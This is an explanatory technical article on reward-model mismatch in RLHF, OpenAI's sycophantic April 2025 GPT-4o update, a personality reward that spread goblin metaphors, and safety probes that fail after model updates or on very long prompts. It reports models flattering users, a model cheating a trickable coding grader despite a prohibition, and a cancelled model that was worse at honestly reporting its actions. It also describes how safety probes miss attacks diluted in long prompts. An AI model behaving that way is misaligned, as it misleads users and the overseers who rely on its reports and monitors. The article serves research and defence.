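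The team then compared reward models' benchmark scores with how well they selected answers in practice. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills. Each of 113 reward models scored these answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt was selected. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its selected answers was 0.87.

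This correlation was itself measured under specific conditions. Malik and colleagues also tried using stronger models to write the answers, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. None of the seven tests measures safety, so the correlation does not show that a good benchmark score leads to better refusals.

### What a mismatch costs in training

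Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Ai2's DPO version, trained on the same preference data as most of the reward models, averaged 60.3. The table gives the ranges for four groups of reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tests, so results are comparable only within a column.

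| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, fitted to data that include Tulu's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately fitted to reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, fitted only to Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

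The nine matched reward models all led to about the same result as DPO, although their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points. Low scores identified the three bad reward models, so the benchmark can be used to rule out a poor one, but above a score of about 50 it did not help to choose among matched models.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at selecting answers, yet they improved the model they trained by an average of only 1.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the matched group. The mismatch therefore removed three quarters of the benefit. The cleanest comparison is between two reward models fitted to the same data with the same learning rate and number of passes. The one built on Llama Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the one built on Tulu (72.9 against 67.9), but the model trained with it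 scored lower (54.5 against 60.4). Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap, and three other reward-model benchmarks, including the first RewardBench, also failed to predict it.

A mismatch in the data reduced the gain less than a mismatch in lineage did. The two reward models in the last row share Tulu's lineage but were trained only on Skywork, a different collection of preferences, while the PPO training used Tulu's prompts. Training with them produced about 60% of the matched group's gain. Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the difference in prompts. The answers may also have contributed, because Tulu's preference data include answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, and a reward model trained only on Skywork had seen none of them. Unfamiliar answers cannot explain the Llama results, though, because one of the Llama-based reward models was trained only on Tulu's data and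 still led to a score of only 56.4.

A team could easily overlook this kind of loss. If it used a mismatched reward model, it would see its language model's score rise from 54.1 to perhaps 56.4 and conclude that the training had worked. It would have to repeat the training with a matched reward model to learn that the score could have been four points higher.

### Why lineage matters, and how far the finding reaches

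Malik and colleagues do not establish why the mismatch does so much harm, but a separate test suggests a possible reason. Reward models of different origins ranked answers by eight language models to 977 prompts, and each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model or family somewhat higher than the other groups did. A reward model built on Llama Instruct may therefore push Tulu towards writing like Llama, whether or not that makes its answers better. Such a bias would matter less in best-of-N selection, because Tulu wrote all the candidates.

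The mismatched models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. A developer who checked only that both belong to the Llama 3.1 family would have missed the difference. The experiment covers only one policy model, and every reward model shared its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads, because PPO is complicated to run when the tokenizers differ. It therefore doesn't show whether a reward model from a different family, such as Alibaba's Qwen, would harm Tulu more, or whether the harm would be as large in larger models.

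Reward models from other families can be useful. In the Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B-Reward, which does not descend from Llama, produced the third-best Llama copy. The reward models there ranked answers that the starting model had already written, so their task was closer to best-of-N selection than to PPO.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of its checkpoint (the finished weights). A developer would train a new reward model on the same preference data with the same settings, but start from the language model that it will later train. The developer can do this only if the original makers have released their data. It also means accepting a lower benchmark score, as in the comparison above, where the Tulu version scored five points lower but trained a much better model. The new reward model will have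 no test results of its own. RewardBench 2 can detect serious failures with little compute, but on this evidence only a trial training run can show whether the reward model suits its policy model.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy model moves

Even a matched reward model becomes less accurate during training, because the policy model's answers move away from those the reward model was fitted to. The direct remedy is to collect preferences on the new answers and fit the reward model again. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of this procedure with a 410-million-parameter policy model. In each round, the current policy model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model chose between them in place of human labellers. The team then fitted a new small reward model and used it to train the policy model.

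Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best. In the first round, quality as measured by the large reward model collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in all variants.

Restarting each round from the original policy model was the most reliable option. When the team continued from the previous round's policy model, that model had often already over-optimised, and the new reward model could not repair it. Developers who discover late that a reward model has gone out of date may therefore have to discard the training done with it.

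New labels cost money, so Ackermann and colleagues reused the old ones. Their method gives each old preference pair a weight that depends on how likely the current policy model is to write those answers:

w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x)]

The team retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, giving more weight to pairs that resembled the policy model's current output. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy model instead of the original one. On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under ordinary PPO. With 6.9 billion parameters, the win rates were 79.8% and 64.9% respectively. A large reward model judged the summaries, but the advantage was similar when GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the judgements.

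Much of this gain probably comes from the changed penalty. In a comparison with a single run per variant, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The weights varied little because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which shrinks even a millionfold ratio to a difference of about 1.4%. The method also requires knowing how probable each old answer was under the model that wrote it. A team that has downloaded a reward model fitted to answers from dozens of models will rarely have those probabilities.

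Huang, Xia and colleagues' *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) introduces R2M, a system that gives the reward model the policy model's hidden states (its internal activations) along with the text. After each training step, R2M updates a small connecting layer and the scoring layer and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. It needs no new human labels because it uses the answers it scored highest and lowest for each prompt as a preference pair.

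With R2M, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a win rate of 38.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with an automated judge, compared with 30.2% after the same reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, the rate rose from 26.0% to 31.2%. The reward model's agreement with held-out preference labels increased from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. R2M learns from its own rankings, so it could reinforce its own mistakes, although the better agreement suggests it did not do so here. If the connecting layer was left untrained, results were worse than with no hidden states at all (27.4% for Llama). The layer is fitted to one policy model's internals, so reusing R2M with another policy model would require training the layer again.

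The frozen reward model in this study was built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the Qwen run is an example of training across families. Even without R2M, it raised Qwen's AlpacaEval win rate from 15.8% to 26.0%. But Qwen's answers also became 43% longer, and its score on a second chat test, MT-Bench, stayed at 6.4. Huang and colleagues did not train Qwen with a reward model from its own family, so their results don't show how much the mismatch reduced the gain.

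### Reward models outside English

Developers also reuse reward models across languages, often after testing them only in English. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated the first RewardBench into 23 languages and tested 25 reward models. Scores fell by an average of 3% for generative reward models, which are ordinary language models prompted to compare answers. They fell by more than 8% for classifier reward models, which output a single number and are the type developers normally use in PPO. URM, a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.8 in Spanish and 64.0 in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9 and 85.2 in all 23 languages.

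Some of the measured gap comes from the translations, since scores rose by 1 to 3% when the team replaced a weaker translation system with Google Translate. Most preference labels still held after translation. In a sample of the cleaned data, native speakers agreed with the original label 94% of the time in Hindi, 95% in Indonesian and 98% in Spanish.

The gap has since narrowed for generative reward models. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models as judges without any special training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.5 on M-RewardBench and 88.0 on the English original, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.6 and 88.8. The smaller model did slightly better across 23 languages than GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024. Anugraha and colleagues then trained their own reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and found that English was still the best language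 for the instructions and for the reasoning the models write before giving a score.

These figures measure how often a reward model picks the right answer. Gureja and colleagues caution that they do not know whether a high score in a language leads to a better language model in that language. Anugraha and colleagues used their reward models to train a policy model, but it was a Qwen3 model, like most of the reward models. Their experiment therefore does not test whether accuracy in many languages still helps when the policy model has another lineage.

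## Two incidents at OpenAI: the sycophantic update of 2025 and the "Nerdy" personality reward

Malik and colleagues could measure the harm from a mismatched reward model because they trained the same language model many times. Companies seldom publish such comparisons for their products, but OpenAI has described two cases in which reward signals changed ChatGPT's behaviour in unintended ways. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter its users, and OpenAI's launch tests did not prevent its release. From late 2025, a reward for one optional personality led several generations of models, including one that never offered that personality, to mention goblins.

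### What changed in the April 2025 update

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one updated model. This model first learns from example answers, then goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

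The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

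A modest change in reward weights can have this effect. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total reward and user feedback 20%, the frank answer scores 0.14 higher overall. If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

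OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. In a shorter, earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), the company said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's teams reached a similar conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

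### Why the launch tests did not stop it

OpenAI chose the update from a handful of candidates that had scored highest on intelligence and safety. The table combines OpenAI's account of the launch tests with Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account.

| Launch test | Result for the April update | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
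| Safety evaluations | Among the best candidates | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | It measured approval, which flattery can raise |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that something was off | OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test |

OpenAI had used this suite for earlier updates, in which the primary signal had more influence. The new reward made a different kind of failure more likely, but the company added no test for it. The A/B test was especially unsuitable because, like the new reward signal, it recorded whether people liked an answer at the time. A model trained to win approval could be expected to do well on such a test. Developers who used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models had the same problem.

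OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it, and staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related topics such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that research part of its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The two accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some testers worried more about tone and style, and that some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers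 had identified the problem fairly precisely before launch. In both accounts, the company released the update because the user data looked good.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

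The previous version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although chief executive Sam Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A sycophancy test that only compared each candidate with its predecessor would therefore have underestimated the problem.

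OpenAI has published no sycophancy score for the April update, so nobody outside the company can say how much more sycophantic it was. How much the update contributed to any harm to users is also unknown. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases span months and several versions of the chatbot, but the update was in general use for only a few days before OpenAI withdrew it.

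### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and to announce every update with its known limitations.

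OpenAI published the first scores three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), while the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the faster GPT-5 model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. The comparison is with the most recent version of GPT-4o as of August 2025, so it doesn't show how the withdrawn version would have scored.

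OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. This directly addressed the cause of the April failure, but it made the score an optimisation target. If the same scoring method produced the test results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that method detects while keeping subtler forms. The system card does not state whether training and testing used different methods. The A/B figures are somewhat stronger evidence because they come from a random sample of answers to real users, although they too depend on a definition of sycophancy.

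OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* later introduced a test set for emotional reliance, one of the research topics missing from the launch process in April. The addendum compares the default models of August and October 2025.

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour appears to have had an effect. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse at honestly reporting which actions it had taken and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. In May 2025 OpenAI had listed deception among the problems that would block a launch.

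### A reward for playfulness that favoured goblins

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and "Nerdy" used to be one of the options. Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a separate reward to encourage this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains that the reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures, which nobody had intended.

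OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, staff began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the review. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause at that point.

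After the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, staff and users noticed a larger increase. This time OpenAI compared personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words. If the words had no effect on the reward, answers containing them would be expected to score higher in about half of the datasets. The percentage does not show how much higher the scores were.

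### How the habit left the personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from other responses. Some of those mentions were surely legitimate, such as those in answers about fantasy games. To check whether the behavior was spreading, the company measured how often the model mentioned the creatures at successive stages of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, they might rise from 0.1% to almost 0.3% without it. OpenAI concludes that the wider behavior probably came from the Nerdy training, though it reports no training run without that reward.

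The habit could then spread to later models through reuse of the model's own answers. Developers often collect answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins. A model trained on them mentions goblins more readily, so the next collection can contain even more. The examples usually look like ordinary good answers, and nothing in the text indicates that a reward for one personality shaped them.

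OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had already withdrawn Nerdy in mid-March, which reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

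Employees noticed the goblin metaphors as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The formal safety tests were unlikely to reveal them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and deception, among other things, and a misplaced metaphor would not normally lower any of these scores. Counting words works well once someone suspects a particular word, but each time in this case, a person had to suspect it first.

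OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The public learned of the instruction when the company posted Codex files on GitHub. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that the resulting attention prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation.

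The mentions of goblins did little harm, and OpenAI notes that a single one could be charming. They were also unusually easy to trace because a text search finds them. If the reward had instead favoured excessive confidence or agreement with the user, the habit could have passed into later models in the same way, and OpenAI would have needed an AI judge or human readers to find it.

### A controlled test of the spread

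Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such habits spread in small open models. They fine-tuned a model on answers that mentioned goblins, always under a system prompt that assigned it a persona. Across three such prompts, the model mentioned goblins in an average of 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. When the model had first learned the habit without any system prompt, the same persona training led it to mention goblins in 72.8% of answers under the training prompt and 68.0% under others.

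The first stage alone produced a rate of 46.4% under the other prompts, so the persona training added about 22 percentage points there. Without the first stage, the persona training added almost nothing. This suggests one way OpenAI's reuse of answers could have made matters worse. Once goblins were in the general training data, further training for a personality might have spread them more widely. But the experiment used example answers instead of rewards, while OpenAI saw the habit spread during reinforcement learning itself.

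Zhao and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning on coding problems, using a grader that the model could trick. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. A prohibition in the system prompt, like the one OpenAI wrote for Codex, may therefore do little to stop behavior learned in training.

Their remedy is to penalise the model during training whenever its answers without a system prompt differ from the original model's. In a fine-tuning test that used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", this reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Developers don't need to know in advance which habit to look for, so the method would have been useful to OpenAI in November 2025. In the coding experiment,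 the penalty also nearly eliminated cheating under the training prompt. That was a benefit in this case, but a developer who used the method while rewarding a personality would have to check that the penalty hadn't removed the personality too.

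## Probes reused after a model update or on longer inputs

Training that changes a model's behavior, as the Nerdy reward did, also changes the activations inside it. Probes read those activations, so a developer who keeps an old probe for an updated model can no longer rely on the probe's earlier test results. In tests on real updates published in 2026, many old probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but thresholds chosen for the old model often flagged far too many prompts, and in one case far too few. Even without an update, probes can fail on inputs much longer than those in their training data.

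### How a probe works

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). To build a simple probe, a developer picks one layer, averages its vectors over some of the tokens and fits a linear classifier to labelled prompts. If x is the averaged vector, the probe's score is

s(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

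where w is a vector of learned weights, b is a constant and d is the number of activations, which is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes are cheap because the model computes the activations anyway.

Each weight in a probe applies to one position in one model's activation vector. Later training may change what information each position holds. If the new model has the same number of activations per layer, the old probe still runs and returns a score, even if the score is no longer meaningful.

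Large changes to the activations can nevertheless be harmless. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that the score depends only on the part of x that lies along w. An update can therefore move the activations far at right angles to w without changing any score, while a small movement along w changes every score. A guard model avoids this problem because it takes the text itself as input.

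### A collapse under simulated updates

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated model updates by adding noise to a model's embeddings. They used a Qwen model to embed 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that people had rated for toxicity. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the embeddings and left it unchanged while they increased the noise. Its ROC-AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

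Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused this collapse as a change of about one degree, but the formulas in their appendix imply a much larger one. Each embedding has length 1 and, in the smaller of their two models, 896 coordinates. The formula for random drift adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate, so the noise vector has a length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

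In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, so the angle between the old and new embeddings is about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. One degree would be correct if 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector. By the same calculation, noise of 0.01 per coordinate turns the embedding by about 17 degrees. The classifier lost less than 5% of its ROC-AUC at noise levels up to 0.01.

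The noise also differs in kind from a real update because it moves each comment's embedding in its own random direction, which mixes toxic comments with harmless ones. A real update applies the same new weights to every text, so similar texts tend to move together. Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding one fixed vector to all embeddings, which is somewhat closer to a real update. According to the score formula, this should shift all scores by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost unchanged. They nevertheless report a drop to about 0.50, which their formulas do not explain.

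The random noise was meant to represent effects such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Measurements of real numerical noise show much smaller effects. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined how activations differ slightly when a server changes its numerical precision or the number of prompts it processes together. In 1,392 tests of probes that read prompts, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

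The study also claims that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless text about 20% harder to separate. But it compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference could come from size. Comparisons within one model family suggest the opposite. Tsatsos trained new probes on eight successors of base models, and each new probe separated the prompts slightly better than the base model's own probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that further training lowered the error of a probe for true and false statements in OLMo-3 models of two sizes.

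Sahoo and colleagues warn that their noise may not resemble real updates, so we can't tell from their study how often updates break probes. The study is more useful for explaining why a probe's confidence gives so little warning of failure. Logistic regression assigns high confidence to any score far from zero, and noise can move a score to the wrong side without leaving it any closer to zero.

### Probes after quantization and fine-tuning

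In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged after real updates. Some updates only quantized the model. Others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Tests | Median change in ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC fell by 0.05 or more | ROC-AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
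|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 1,440 | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 1,680 tests after fine-tuning are narrower evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only four sets of added weights per model, each tested with many probes. Still, the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also found it. Its standard probes on Qwen2.5 3B lost 8 to 10 points of ROC-AUC (on a scale of 100) after the model learned to refuse more requests, and quantization alone caused no comparable loss.

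In Duan's tests, how much a probe's performance fell depended on what it detected. Across all updates, ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, and 8% for probes trained to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal data from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal-data probes use.

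Fine-tuning mostly moved the information instead of erasing it. Duan trained new probes on the updated model in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost ROC-AUC. Duan could often repair the old probe without new labels by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitting a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the loss or brought ROC-AUC above 0.70.

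Bakker and Louizos reduced the performance loss in advance by having their probes read the similarity between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts, rather than the raw activations.

### New model versions and old thresholds

Tsatsos found much better transfer, even after heavier training. He trained a probe on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 450 prompts from the benchmark XSTest. Its safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", contain alarming words similar to those in its unsafe prompts. He then applied each probe to two successors of its base model: the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version trained to imitate answers selected with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

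The probes' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Distillation rotated the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, about as much as the noise that made the classifier fail in the simulation.

Tsatsos also found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions, after a rotation by an angle θ, an old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two classes, or 87% for 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98%, which in every family was more than this formula gives. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to w, which does not affect the score.

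The probes ranked prompts well but were not good filters. At their default threshold, the four base probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of them.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect directly by setting each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then applying the probe and threshold unchanged to the new one. Across 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. The table shows six of the 18 tests.

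| Update | New false positive rate ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
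| Tulu 3 8B SFT to its DPO version | 0.8 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it is averaged over many random splits of the prompts. The change in the last row is more dangerous, because the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before and raised fewer false alarms, so users would have had less reason to complain. ROC-AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests.

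A model update that raises all of a probe's scores equally increases the false positive rate at a fixed threshold without changing ROC-AUC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them, which places it 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags about 9% of harmless prompts. ROC-AUC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, which preserves the ranking. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests, which included other layers.

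The purpose of the new training also mattered. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. At the worst layer, the old probe then flagged 21 times the intended share of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on general instructions. They ran each kind of training only once, but the result suggests that a safety update may be especially likely to disrupt a safety probe.

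Resetting the threshold takes little work and no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from their scores. In nine tests, all starting from base models, this brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. These tests did not include the Mistral update that halved detection. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones, as Duan did, was less reliable for restoring the false positive rate. With one way of fitting the map, the rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another it did so in 13.

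It is unclear why Duan's probes lost so much more ROC-AUC than the others, though the choice of layer may partly explain it. Duan tested six fixed layers, while Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, picked the layer that worked best before the update. Shire and Kim saw larger falls, of up to 0.106, at other layers. The studies also used different models, tasks and training data, and none varied these factors one at a time.

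### Probes for short prompts applied to long ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the model fixed and changed the inputs. Their probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. To make the harmful long prompts, they placed an attack request before, after or within the code.

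A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks because the ordinary tokens diluted the attack's score. If a 200-token attack scores +10 per token and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is still about −1, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. An attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more than others, missed 88%. Its weights add up to 1 across the whole prompt, so a large amount of ordinary code can still outweigh a short attack.

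Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several parallel scorers and uses the highest-scoring token for each. One version missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, because a longer text has more harmless tokens that might score high. Their preferred design takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest, so a single odd token matters less. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at one based on maximums.

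The table compares the preferred design with older probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
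| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Ten-token maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
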